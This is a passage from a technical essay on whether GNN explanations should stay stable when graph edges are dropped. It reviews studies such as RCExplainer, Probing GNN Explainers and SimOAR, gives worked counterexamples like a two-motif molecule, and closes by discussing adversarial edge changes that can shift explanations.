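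A breast-cancer study illustrates how much an explanation can depend on the recorded network. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a GNN to distinguish 1,109 tumour samples from 113 samples of normal tissue. The node features were the gene activity in each sample. The edges came from STRING, a database of protein associations, and were the same for every sample. To save computing time, the researchers kept only the 100,000 edges with the highest confidence scores from physical experiments.

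They then gave each protein a hub score, which compares the relevance of proteins one or two steps away from it with that of more distant ones. With Integrated Gradients as the explainer, the ranking by hub score correlated at 0.72 with the ranking by number of neighbours. When the researchers subtracted the part of the scores that a regression on the log number of neighbours could predict, TP53, a tumour suppressor gene, fell from rank 79 to 194, and BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, fell from 900 to 2,037. The number of neighbours has biological meaning, since well-connected proteins often matter in disease, but it also depends on what laboratories have detected and where the researchers set the cut-off.

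Higgins and colleagues did not drop edges at random, so their results do not show how robust the rankings are to edge loss. A test on their data would need to drop the same edges from all 1,222 samples in each draw, because an interaction that nobody has detected is missing from every sample. If each sample lost different edges, the study's averaging of relevance across samples would hide much of the effect.

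Dropping every edge with the same probability would also miss a likely bias in the data. Scientists study some proteins far more than others, so undetected interactions probably cluster around the neglected ones. In the study's network, TP53 has 2,055 neighbours and BRCA1 has 774. At $p = 0.1$, they would keep about 1,850 and 697, with standard deviations of only 14 and 8. Their order would almost never change, and a ranking based only on the number of neighbours would look highly robust. The argument from missing data is thus strongest where gaps are close to random. For a protein network, one should also vary the confidence cut-off and see whether the explanation changes.

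### Fitting one graph or many

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* also argues that unstable explanations can result from overfitting. GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for every graph. A molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset has about 31 bonds, so the explainer adjusts about 31 numbers to preserve a single prediction. Many masks may do that almost equally well, in which case a trivial change to the molecule can shift the optimisation from one to another. Instability would then be a sign that the explainer has fitted incidental details of the graph along with whatever the model relies on.

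To fix this, the paper bases explanations on something that many graphs share. RCExplainer does this in two stages. The first stage deals with the last part of the GNN, which turns a single vector $x$ for the whole graph into class scores. If this part uses piecewise linear functions such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), flat boundaries divide the space of possible vectors into regions, and all graphs in the same region get the same class. One can use any training graph to compute a boundary $B(x) = w^\top x + b = 0$, where $w$ is the gradient of the gap between the two highest class scores.

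RCExplainer samples 50 boundaries per class. It then selects them one at a time to form a region that contains as many of the class's training graphs as possible and excludes other classes as far as the sample allows. It sets the enclosed graphs aside and repeats until every training graph belongs to a region.

In the second stage, a small network like PGExplainer's learns to assign each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation. Let $x_S$ be the GNN's vector for the graph when these probabilities serve as edge weights, and $x_R$ its vector when the weights are one minus the probabilities. If $n$ boundaries enclose the graph's region, the two main training losses are

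$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(-B_i(x)\,B_i(x_S)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{opp}} = \min_i\, \sigma\big(B_i(x)\,B_i(x_R)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first loss is small when the explanation alone lies on the same side of every boundary as the full graph. The second is small when removing the explanation pushes the graph across at least one boundary. Two further terms favour short explanations and probabilities close to 0 or 1.

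According to the researchers, the method is robust because a region's boundaries reflect logic that the GNN applies to many graphs, which makes them hard to overfit to the noise in one. A slightly altered graph will usually stay in its region. This makes robustness likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the trained network explains a new graph using only the node vectors, not the boundaries, and those vectors change when edges are dropped.

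The researchers ran their test, which combines feature noise and edge changes, on BA-2Motifs and two molecular datasets, Mutagenicity and NCI1. They averaged the AUC for the original top eight edges over ten runs and plotted it against the noise level.

RCExplainer had the highest AUC on all three datasets. GNNExplainer had the lowest on most of them, partly because of its large noise floor. PGExplainer, with its shared network, was generally more robust, but it came close to RCExplainer only on Mutagenicity and fell well behind on the other two datasets. The results were similar when the target was the top four or twelve edges. The researchers also compared top-ranked nodes, which let them include SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, and RCExplainer again did best.

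Comparing RCExplainer with a version that lacks the shared boundaries isolates their effect. Both versions train one network across many graphs, but the losses in the version without boundaries use the GNN's confidence in the predicted class directly. Its explanations were clearly less robust on BA-2Motifs and NCI1, so the shared boundaries appear to help beyond the effect of training on many graphs.

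The paper's account of PGExplainer's uneven results is less convincing. It suggests that molecules in Mutagenicity share structures such as carbon rings, which makes them easier to recognise despite noise, while graphs in the other two datasets have little in common. That may be true of NCI1, but every graph in BA-2Motifs contains one of two motifs. An explainer could also look robust on Mutagenicity by marking carbon rings in every molecule, whether or not the GNN used them.

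Supporters of the test can also point to accuracy. On four node-classification benchmarks with planted motifs, the researchers measured how well each explainer's scores separated motif edges from other edges. The AUC in this table uses the motif as the target, not an earlier explanation:

| Explainer | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
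| PGExplainer | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.907 |
| RCExplainer | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

The order is the same as in most of the robustness results, as we would expect if overfitting made explanations both unstable and inaccurate. But the evidence is limited because it covers only three explainers, and the robustness results come from graph classification, while these results come from node classification.

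### Testing without a ground truth

Nobody can compute an accuracy table like the one above for most real graphs, so *Probing GNN Explainers* defines stability and faithfulness without reference to a correct explanation. It applies both measures to seven explainers and two random baselines on nine real datasets. The Random Edges baseline gives random scores to the edges of the node in question, and Random Node Features gives random scores to the node's features.

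The stability test used a perturbed copy $u'$ of each node $u$. Each feature had a 10 per cent chance of receiving Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The test also rewired the node's edges with a small probability, which the paper does not specify. Rewiring replaces one neighbour with another, so the node loses one edge and gains another. As in most such tests, the perturbation should not change the prediction.

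The researchers kept the top quarter of features or edges in each explanation, which gives a mask of ones and zeros. Instability is the normalised L1 distance between the masks for $u$ and $u'$. For masks of this kind, that amounts to the share of entries on which they differ. Unfaithfulness is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \big\lVert f(\mathcal{G}_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, \mathcal{G}_{u'})) \big\rVert_2 ,$$

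where $\mathcal{K}$ contains $u$ and its perturbed copies, $\mathcal{G}_{u'}$ is the part of the graph that the model uses for $u'$, and $t$ removes everything that the explanation $E_u$ marks as unimportant. The same explanation has to work for all the copies. Even this measure of faithfulness therefore assumes that a good explanation holds for similar inputs.

Two of the datasets show how varied the results were. In the Credit defaulter graph, the nodes are 30,000 people, linked by similarities in payment behaviour and demographics, and the model predicts whether they will pay their credit card bill on time. In ogbn-arxiv, the nodes are 169,343 computer-science papers, linked by citations, and the model predicts their subject. Lower is better in every column:

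| Method | Credit defaulter: unfaithfulness | Credit defaulter: instability | ogbn-arxiv: unfaithfulness | ogbn-arxiv: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMASK | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.586 | 0.125 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.283 | 0.156 | 0.413 | 0.270 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.374 |
| Plain gradient | 0.092 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.359 |
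| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.364 | 0.338 | 0.381 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.430 | 0.376 |
| Random Edges | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.378 |
| Random Node Features | 0.098 | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.375 |

The figure 0.375 is the share of entries on which two masks differ if each selects a quarter of the entries at random ($2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$). Random Edges scored almost exactly that on both graphs. The same calculation explains the 0.426. People in the Credit defaulter graph have 13 features, a quarter of which rounds up to 4, and $2 \times \frac{4}{13} \times \frac{9}{13} = 0.426$.

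On both graphs, GNNExplainer's selections before and after the perturbation thus overlapped about as much as two random selections would. On ogbn-arxiv, only GraphMASK and PGM-Explainer were far from the chance level. This is probably the best evidence for the view, because the test did not require the correct explanations to show that some established explainers return selections that hardly carry over to a similar input. The faithfulness scores are also concerning, since GNNExplainer and Random Edges differ by only 0.001 on each graph.

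On the Credit defaulter graph, GraphMASK was the most stable and the most faithful method. On ogbn-arxiv it was again the most stable, but it was the least faithful of the nine methods, so a good stability score is much harder to interpret than a bad one.

These results are limited as evidence about edge loss because the perturbation combines rewiring with feature noise, which is not always small. On Cora, a paper has 1,433 features, each recording whether a word is present (1) or absent (0). The noise changes about 143 of them by amounts comparable to the difference between present and absent. The instability scores on Cora also cannot have been calculated in the same way as those in the table. Integrated Gradients scored 0.894 on Cora, but two masks that each select a quarter of the entries can differ on at most half of them. The averages across datasets, such as surrogate methods being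 55.1 per cent better on stability, therefore combine scores that may not be comparable.

Results on MUTAG, the only graph-classification dataset (4,337 molecules), give little evidence about which method is more stable. Plain gradients had an instability of 0.363 and GNNExplainer 0.490, but the standard errors were 0.129 and 0.046, respectively.

The researchers also found a correlation of 0.85 between instability and what they call counterfactual fairness mismatch, which they measure by flipping a sensitive attribute such as gender and comparing the explanations before and after. Both quantities are distances between the explanations for a node and for an altered copy of it, so much of the correlation may come from their definitions.

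### What the stability bounds imply for edge loss

*Probing GNN Explainers* also derives upper bounds on instability. For explanations that consist of the plain gradient with respect to a node's features, the bound is

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert_p \le \gamma_3\, \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert_p ,$$

where $x_u$ and $x_{u'}$ are the original and perturbed features, and $\gamma_3$ is a constant that grows with the size of the model's weights. If only the edges change, the features are identical and the right-hand side is zero. Taken literally, the theorem implies that losing an edge never changes a gradient explanation.

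That is false, even for the simple model in the proof, which has one round of message passing and one classification layer. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_u} f = (y_u - \hat y_u)\, W_{fc}^\top\, \sigma\Big(W_a x_u + W_n \sum_{v \in N(u)} x_v\Big)\, W_a^\top .$$

Here $y_u$ is the true class, $\hat y_u$ is the model's output, and $W_a$, $W_n$ and $W_{fc}$ are the weights for the node's own features, its neighbours' features and the classification layer. The neighbours affect the gradient through the sum inside $\sigma$. The proof drops that sum because the probability of rewiring is very small, but a rare change can still be large. Suppose all the weights are 1, $x_u = 0$, and the two neighbours have values 2 and −2. The sum is 0, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the neighbour with value −2 disappears, the sum is 2 and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. With the model's output held fixed, as in the proof, the gradient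 grows by 76 per cent.

Keeping the neighbours in the proof gives a bound that does apply to edge loss. If the features stay fixed and $u$ loses a set $D$ of neighbours, the same steps lead to

$$\lVert \Delta \nabla \rVert \le C\, \lVert W_n \rVert\, \Big\lVert \sum_{v \in D} x_v \Big\rVert, \qquad C = \lVert y_u - \hat y_u \rVert\, \lVert W_{fc} \rVert\, \lVert W_a \rVert^2 / \lVert W_a \rVert .$$

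The last part of $C$ reduces to $\lVert W_a \rVert$. If the test drops each edge with probability $p$, the average of the right-hand side is at most $p\, C\, \lVert W_n \rVert \sum_{v \in N(u)} \lVert x_v \rVert$. For this model, the bound on the average change is therefore proportional to $p$, which fits the expectation that mild edge loss should have only a small effect. The change in an individual draw can be much larger than the average.

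The result requires a smooth model. The proof uses softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, but the GNNs in the experiments used ReLU. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. If a unit's input is close to zero, losing one weak neighbour can switch the unit's whole contribution to the gradient on or off, so no constant limits the change in the gradient relative to what was lost.

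The researchers checked their stability bounds on a graph of German credit applicants and found no violations. That check could not reveal the problem with edges, because the feature noise kept the right-hand side of the bounds above zero. Their bound for GraphLIME does not cover pure edge loss either. It requires inverting a matrix built from the feature noise. Without that noise, every entry of the matrix is 1, so it has no inverse.

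The bound for GraphMASK is more useful here:

$$\lVert z^l_{u',v} - z^l_{u,v} \rVert_2 \le \gamma_4^l\, \lVert q^l_{u',v} - q^l_{u,v} \rVert_2 .$$

The score $z^l_{u,v}$ indicates whether layer $l$ can do without the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $q^l_{u,v}$ joins the two nodes' vectors at that layer. After the first round of message passing, these vectors depend on the surrounding edges, so the right-hand side responds to edge loss. An edge's score can change a lot only if the GNN's own vectors do, or if $\gamma_4^l$ is large. (The proof treats the mean and standard deviation used in layer normalisation as fixed after training. Standard layer normalisation recomputes them for each input, so $\gamma_4^l$ is not strictly a constant.)

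In the first layer, $q$ contains only the raw features of the two end nodes. Dropping other edges does not change those features, so every surviving edge keeps the same first-layer score. This would be true even if GraphMASK's weights were random, so some of its stability comes from the form of its equations and is not evidence that it has identified what the GNN uses.

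## The view that a stable explanation can still be wrong

Part of GraphMASK's stability comes from its equations, regardless of what the GNN has learned. This leads to a broader objection to the edge-dropping test, that an explanation can stay stable when edges are dropped without describing the model at all. Another objection is that a correct explanation sometimes has to change even though the prediction doesn't. If both objections are right, a high stability score is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, and a low score doesn't always indicate a fault.

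### An explainer that ignores the model

An explainer for molecules could score each bond by adding the atomic numbers of its two atoms. A carbon–carbon bond would get 12, a carbon–nitrogen bond 13 and a carbon–chlorine bond 23. This explainer never runs the GNN, so it returns the same scores for a model of toxicity, a model of solubility and a model with random weights. Dropping a bond doesn't change any atom, so every remaining bond keeps its score. All five similarity measures therefore give a perfect 1 on the remaining bonds at any dropping probability, and the noise floor is zero.

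Counting dropped edges as zeros does not fix this. Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds and each is dropped with probability $p = 0.1$. If all the bonds have equal scores, the zero-filled cosine averages about 0.95. If one bond has all the relevance, the average is at most 0.90, because the cosine is 0 whenever that bond is dropped. So for a model that relies on one bond, the correct explanation would do worse than an uninformative one that scores every bond equally.

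Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made the same point about explanations in general. They define sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a small distance of the input, and note that a "vacuous constant explanation" minimises it. They therefore pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity, which compares the scores with the model's output. For edge removal, let $z_e$ be 1 if a draw removes edge $e$ and 0 otherwise. Infidelity is then

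$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_e z_e s_e - \big(f(G) - f(G')\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

The scores of the removed edges should add up to the fall in the model's output, and infidelity measures how far they are from doing so. Suppose a graph has three edges, and the model outputs 1 if a particular one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Scoring that edge 1 and the others 0 gives an infidelity of 0. An explanation that always scores each edge 1/3 is stable, but its infidelity is 0.06 at $p = 0.1$.

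The same random draws can serve both tests. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) measures faithfulness with random edge perturbations, including outright removal, and averages over 500 sampled points. It also argues that an explanation should be sensitive to the model's trained parameters. One can check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and rerunning the explainer. The atomic-number rule fails this check because its explanation stays the same.

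Accuracy on planted motifs is a weaker safeguard. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) warns that trivial explanations can do well on such benchmarks, such as a node's nearest neighbours or personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the target node visits them. If a node belongs to a five-node house motif, the edges closest to it will include much of the house, whether or not the GNN uses them.

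### A model with two sufficient motifs

The objection that a correct explanation may have to change needs a more careful example. Suppose three of a molecule's 30 bonds form motif A, three others form motif B, and the remaining 24 have no effect on the model. The model outputs 1 ("toxic") if A or B is complete, and 0 otherwise. An explainer returns the smallest set of edges that is enough for the prediction. A and B are the same size, and when both are complete, it returns A.

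1. On the full molecule, both motifs are present. The explainer gives each edge of A a score of 1 and every other edge a score of 0.
2. A random draw removes one edge of A and leaves B complete.
3. The model still outputs 1, because B is enough. The label filter keeps the draw.
4. The two remaining edges of A no longer matter. On their own they would not produce the prediction, and deleting them would not change it.
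5. The explainer now returns B. On the surviving edges, the original explanation has relevance only in A and the new one only in B, so their cosine is 0.

An explainer that kept returning the remains of A would score 1 on this draw, yet its explanation would be false.

Draws that break motif A but leave B intact are common. At $p = 0.1$, each motif survives with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so a draw breaks A and leaves B intact with probability $0.271 \times 0.729 = 0.198$. A draw breaks both with probability 0.073, and the filter discards those draws. The correct explanation therefore switches from A to B in $0.198/0.927$, or 21 per cent, of the remaining draws.

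One could reply that the explainer should have included both motifs, and the usual measures of faithfulness support this. An explanation containing only A gets the ideal result on Fidelity−, because keeping only A preserves the output, but the worst result on Fidelity+, because deleting A does not change the output. An explanation with all six edges does well on both.

Shapley values are one way to give credit to both motifs. An edge's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders of adding the edges to the graph. On the full molecule, each of the six motif edges gets 1/6. After A loses an edge, B's edges get 1/3 each and A's remaining edges get 0. The cosine on surviving edges is $\sqrt{3/5} = 0.77$, much better than 0 but well below 1. Shapley values also change when the draw breaks B, whereas the explainer that prefers A still returns A.

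| Explainer | Cosine when A loses one edge and B is complete | Average cosine over label-preserving draws |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns whatever is left of A | 1 | 1 |
| Returns one complete motif, A if possible | 0 | 0.79 |
| Shapley values | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The explainer with the only perfect score in the table becomes wrong. The other two describe the model correctly on every graph, and their scores differ only because they treat redundant evidence differently.

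A stricter filter would help with some models. Suppose the model adds up its evidence, so that the logit is 4 with both motifs, 1 with one and −2 with neither. The predicted probability of "toxic" then falls from 0.98 to 0.73 when A breaks. A filter on the probability would discard this draw, although a filter on the label would keep it. No filter on the output can help with the original model, because its output is exactly 1 before and after A breaks.

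*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) avoids the problem by defining robustness only for perturbations that are irrelevant to the mechanism behind the prediction. Breaking A is relevant to the mechanism even though the label holds, so the definition doesn't cover it. The definition seems right to me in principle, but it is hard to apply because it requires knowing which edges are irrelevant to the mechanism, which is what an explainer is supposed to find out.

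Redundant evidence also occurs outside invented models. In a benchmark built around house motifs, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle inside it. If a draw removes an edge of the roof, the square is still enough. *GNNX-BENCH* found that different runs of an explainer returned different edges while the quality of the explanations hardly varied, as one would expect if several sets of edges were each enough for the prediction.

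A description of the whole model would not have to change in the two-motif case, because "toxic if A or B is complete" holds for every molecule. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a whole model by generating graphs that the model assigns to a class with high confidence, and different random starts can produce different graphs if the model relies on several features. But the edge-dropping test applies to explanations of single predictions, and those depend on which motif is present.

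### Accuracy and stability in the same experiment

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy and stability of five explainers. Accuracy is the AUC against the planted motif. To test stability, they attached two noise nodes at random in each of ten trials, leaving the motif intact. The stability score is the size of the average change in accuracy across the trials, so a lower score means a more stable method.

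Two of the methods are new here. DeepLift, which comes from computer vision, decomposes the output into contributions from the inputs. GNN-GI is a simplified version of GNN-LRP that multiplies gradients by inputs.

| Method | BA-Shapes: accuracy | BA-Shapes: stability score | BA-Community: accuracy | BA-Community: stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 0.924 | 0.187 | 0.836 | 0.124 |
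| GNNExplainer | 0.879 | 0.172 | 0.919 | 0.182 |
| GNN-GI | 0.837 | 0.136 | 0.829 | 0.172 |
| PGExplainer | 0.715 | 0.052 | 0.684 | 0.118 |
| DeepLift | 0.570 | 0.043 | 0.419 | 0.084 |

DeepLift was the most stable method on both datasets and by far the least accurate. On BA-Community its accuracy was below the 0.5 expected from random scores. GraphMASK was similar on ogbn-arxiv, with low instability and high unfaithfulness.

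Yuan and colleagues also remark that methods with higher accuracy tended to have higher stability scores. A higher score means less stability, so the more accurate methods tended to be less stable. On BA-Shapes, the ranking by accuracy is exactly the reverse of the ranking by stability. On BA-Community, only GNN-LRP and GNN-GI break the pattern.

However, much of this pattern may come from the way the score works. DeepLift's accuracy on BA-Shapes was only 0.07 above chance, so noise that made its scores worthless would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.07, whereas GNN-LRP's could have fallen by 0.42. A rough correction is to divide each stability score by the method's accuracy above 0.5, assuming that the changes were losses. On BA-Shapes, DeepLift is then the least stable method, at 0.62, compared with 0.44 for GNN-LRP and 0.24 for PGExplainer. On BA-Community, leaving out DeepLift, the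 order from most to least stable is GNN-LRP (0.37), GNNExplainer (0.43), GNN-GI (0.52) and PGExplainer (0.64), so the more accurate methods tend to look more stable.

The survey therefore gives good evidence that a poor explainer can have an excellent stability score, but not that there is a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Yuan and colleagues suggest treating the stability score as an error bar on the accuracy. This is sensible, because the stability score is useful only alongside the accuracy.

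### Unstable edges as a sign of noise

Other work suggests that stability and quality can improve together. When Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over inputs close to the original, this moderate smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties of explanations, cites work in which smoothing made gradient-based scores less faithful.

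The most direct evidence on graphs comes from Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. They studied self-interpretable GNNs, which produce an explanation as part of each prediction. These models compute node vectors by message passing, then use the vectors of each edge's two end nodes to give that edge a score between 0 and 1. They multiply the edges by their scores and predict from the weighted graph.

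Feeding that weighted graph back into the same model produces a second set of scores. These often differ from the first because edges with low scores now carry weaker messages, which changes the node vectors that the edge scores depend on. The researchers call this mismatch self-inconsistency.

On BA-2Motifs, scores changed mainly for some edges outside the motif and stayed almost the same for motif edges. Tai and colleagues propose that the model learns a signal that marks certain edges as important or unimportant regardless of what surrounds them. Other edges lack this signal, so their scores depend on nearby messages and change with them.

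The researchers tested this idea on SMGNN, a model trained with a penalty on the total score of all edges. They compared the change in each edge's score with the average change among neighbouring edges. With a weak penalty, the scores of motif edges were largely stable, while those of other edges followed their neighbours more closely. With the strongest penalty, the motif edges depended on their neighbours even more than the other edges did, and the model's accuracy fell from about 95–97 per cent to 81 per cent. Instability is therefore a sign of an unimportant edge only if the penalty is weak enough for the model to give important edges high scores.

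The paper uses the effect to correct explanations. If $m_e^{(1)}$ and $m_e^{(2)}$ are an edge's two scores, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m_e = \max\left(0,\; \left(1 - \eta\, \big|m_e^{(1)} - m_e^{(2)}\big|\right) m_e^{(1)}\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a motif edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while an edge outside the motif scores 0.85 and then 0.45. With $\eta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.78 and 0.51, which puts them in the right order.

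Tai and colleagues applied the correction to four kinds of self-interpretable GNN on BA-2Motifs and three molecular datasets. The AUC against the known explanations rose in all 16 combinations with GIN as the underlying network, and in 15 of 16 with GraphSAGE. With GIN, the gains were tiny on BA-2Motifs, where every model already had an AUC above 98 per cent. They were largest on Benzene, where the AUC of a graph attention network (GAT) rose from 83.5 to 87.4 per cent.

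The effect on faithfulness was mixed. The researchers used a version of Fidelity− that measures how often the predicted class changes. For GAT, this rate fell from 2.06 to 1.24 per cent on Benzene but rose from 0.37 to 1.22 per cent on Mutagenicity. They attribute such results to off-distribution graphs and to the measure's bias towards explanations that keep redundant edges. Both causes are plausible, but the evidence still links stability more firmly to agreement with known motifs than to faithfulness.

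The same paper contains a real example of Yeh and colleagues' constant explanation. It compares the correction with an earlier method that trains the model to give the same scores on both passes. When the researchers trained GAT this way on Mutagenicity, its average edge score was 0.9999, so nearly every edge had the maximum score. The predicted class never changed when the model received only the explanation, because the explanation was almost the whole molecule. But the AUC fell from 91.7 to 81.8 per cent. Adding a penalty on the total score lowered the average score to about 0.10 and raised the AUC to 98.3 per cent.

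These findings do not contradict the two-motif argument. The second pass weakens edges that already had low scores and leaves high-scoring edges nearly intact, so it rarely breaks the motif in the explanation, whereas random dropping breaks that motif as readily as any other part of the graph. Tai and colleagues also call their account of signals a mechanistic perspective rather than a causal proof, and they tested only models with built-in explanations.

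### Holding the explanation fixed

One can also keep the explanation fixed, randomly drop edges from the rest of the graph, and check whether the prediction stays the same. *Zorro* (2021), which introduced an explainer of the same name, used an early version of this idea. Its measure, RDT-Fidelity, is the expected quality of the prediction after randomising everything outside the explanation. *Zorro* treats this as a form of stability, although the explainer runs only once.

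Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, developed the idea for edges. Their measure is called OOD-resistant adversarial robustness (OAR), where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. It works as follows:

1. Run the explainer once and fix the edges in its explanation.
2. Delete a set share of the graph's edges at random, choosing only from edges outside the explanation.
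3. Run the GNN on the result and record the probability of the original class.
4. Repeat, and take a weighted average of these probabilities. A higher average means a better explanation.

The weights reduce the influence of off-distribution graphs. A separate neural network learns to reconstruct graphs from the dataset, and a graph that it reconstructs badly gets a low weight. A simplified version, SimOAR, uses an unweighted average and deletes only a small share of the edges.

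The two-motif molecule shows how this differs from a stability test. Suppose A has lost one edge, which leaves 29 edges, and SimOAR deletes three more. If the explanation is B, the deletions cannot remove any of B's edges, so the model always outputs 1 and the score is 1. If the explanation is the two remaining edges of A, the deletions can remove edges from B, and the score is the probability that B stays intact, $\binom{24}{3} / \binom{27}{3} = 0.69$. SimOAR therefore scores the explanation that moved to B higher, whereas the stability test scores the one that stayed with A higher.

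The atomic-number rule has no advantage here either, because SimOAR never compares two explanations. An explainer that picked A or B at random would get the top score, since either one is enough for the prediction. SimOAR tests what an explanation contains, so a stability test is still necessary to find out whether the explainer would return the same explanation again. Fang and colleagues classify their measure under faithfulness, not stability.

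To evaluate OAR, they used it to rank six explainers and compared the result with a ranking by Recall, the share of a known explanation's edges that an explainer finds. They did the same for a removal-based measure, which runs the GNN on the explanation alone, and a generation-based measure, which uses a generative model to build a new graph around the explanation. The datasets were BA3 and TR3 (both with planted motifs), Mutagenicity, and MNIST-sp (images of handwritten digits turned into graphs).

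| Dataset | Removal-based | Generation-based | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-sp | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The paper calls these figures Kendall correlations, but they match the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order. Chance is therefore 0.5, not 0, and the alternatives did worse than chance on MNIST-sp. OAR agreed with Recall on all or nearly all pairs. (On MNIST-sp, the paper's ranking by Recall reverses two explainers that differ by 0.4 points. Correcting this gives 0.87 for OAR and 1.00 for SimOAR.)

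The researchers also scored random subgraphs that contained a controlled share of the known explanation. OAR and SimOAR scores generally rose with that share, while scores from the alternative measures fell when the share was high. Agreement was weaker when they compared individual explanations instead of averages for whole explainers. On four node-classification benchmarks, OAR's correlation with Recall was 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for the removal-based measure. OAR thus appears more useful for choosing an explainer than for judging a single explanation.

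*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark that includes RDT-Fidelity, points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation. Likewise, an explanation that contains the whole graph gets a perfect score from SimOAR because there is nothing left to delete, so comparisons should use explanations of equal size. Redundancy can also hide mistakes. An explanation made of three irrelevant edges would score 0.93 on the undamaged two-motif molecule, because three random deletions rarely break both motifs.

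On the other hand, the measure is fast to compute because the explainer doesn't have to run again. SimOAR took about one millisecond per graph in these experiments, so it is practical even for slow explainers such as SubgraphX, for which a stability test can take days.

### Is stability necessary?

Defenders of the edge-dropping test can accept that stability is not sufficient but reply that it is still necessary, and that it should be read alongside a measure of faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which is not about graphs, supports this reply. It argues that without robustness, several interpretations can fit the same behaviour and each may suggest something different, so robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones.

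The advice to use both measures is sound and deals with the atomic-number rule, but it is not simple to follow because researchers disagree on how to measure faithfulness. *L2XGNN* (2022) notes this disagreement and criticises a measure that swaps the end nodes of two edges, since the GNN may naturally make a different prediction on the rewired graph.

The two-motif case is a counterexample to the usual claim that a correct explanation must be stable. Both of the correct explainers scored below 1 on draws that preserved the label, and one of them scored 0 on some. Several explanations exist in that case because the model has several sufficient grounds for its prediction, so the lack of a single stable answer reflects the model rather than a defect in the explainer. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) likewise treats faithfulness and robustness as properties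 that a method has to balance for each task, which there would be less need to do if every faithful explanation were robust.

An explanation should, however, stay the same when the dropped edges play no part in the prediction. Both correct explainers meet this condition, since they score 1 on every draw that spares both motifs. A test can approximate the condition by protecting the original top-scored edges, dropping only others, and running the explainer again. In the two-motif molecule, the explainer that prefers A would then always return A, and Shapley values would also stay the same if the protected set included all six motif edges. A low score on this test is much harder to justify, after allowing for the noise floor.

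A low score from a test that used ordinary random dropping needs a second check before it counts against the explainer. For draws in which the explanation changed, one can apply SimOAR to the old and new explanations on the reduced graph, after removing the dropped edges from the old one and matching their sizes where possible. If the new explanation protects the prediction and what remains of the old one does not, the explanation should have changed.

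## The view that the worst edge change matters more than a random one

A random test can also be too lenient, because a few edges may control an explanation and random draws seldom remove exactly those. For this reason, *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* describes earlier studies of random changes as "mild" and calls for testing explainers against changes chosen to do damage.

The concern is partly about security. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, imagine a GNN that flags a social-network user as malicious, with an explainer that points to the user's links with other malicious accounts. If someone adds links between that user and ordinary accounts, the prediction may stay the same while the explanation moves to the new links, and a moderator may then suspect the wrong people. The view also has some force without an attacker, because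 someone who has to act on a single explanation wants to know how easily it could fail, which an average over random edge changes doesn't measure.

### One decisive pair among 435

Suppose a graph has 30 edges, and its explanation changes completely if two particular edges disappear but hardly changes otherwise. Thirty edges form $30 \times 29 / 2 = 435$ pairs. If each draw removes one pair at random, the chance that 100 draws all miss the decisive one is

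$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{435}\right)^{100} \approx 0.79 .$$

With 30 edges, it takes about 1,300 random draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the worst pair to remove. Checking all 435 pairs takes fewer runs and is certain to find it. At the speed measured in the RCExplainer paper, this would take GNNExplainer less than nine minutes. But the number of cases grows quickly as more edges are changed. There are 4,060 ways to remove three of the 30 edges. If additions count as well, a molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms where an edge could be added or removed, which gives 94,395 ways to change two edges.

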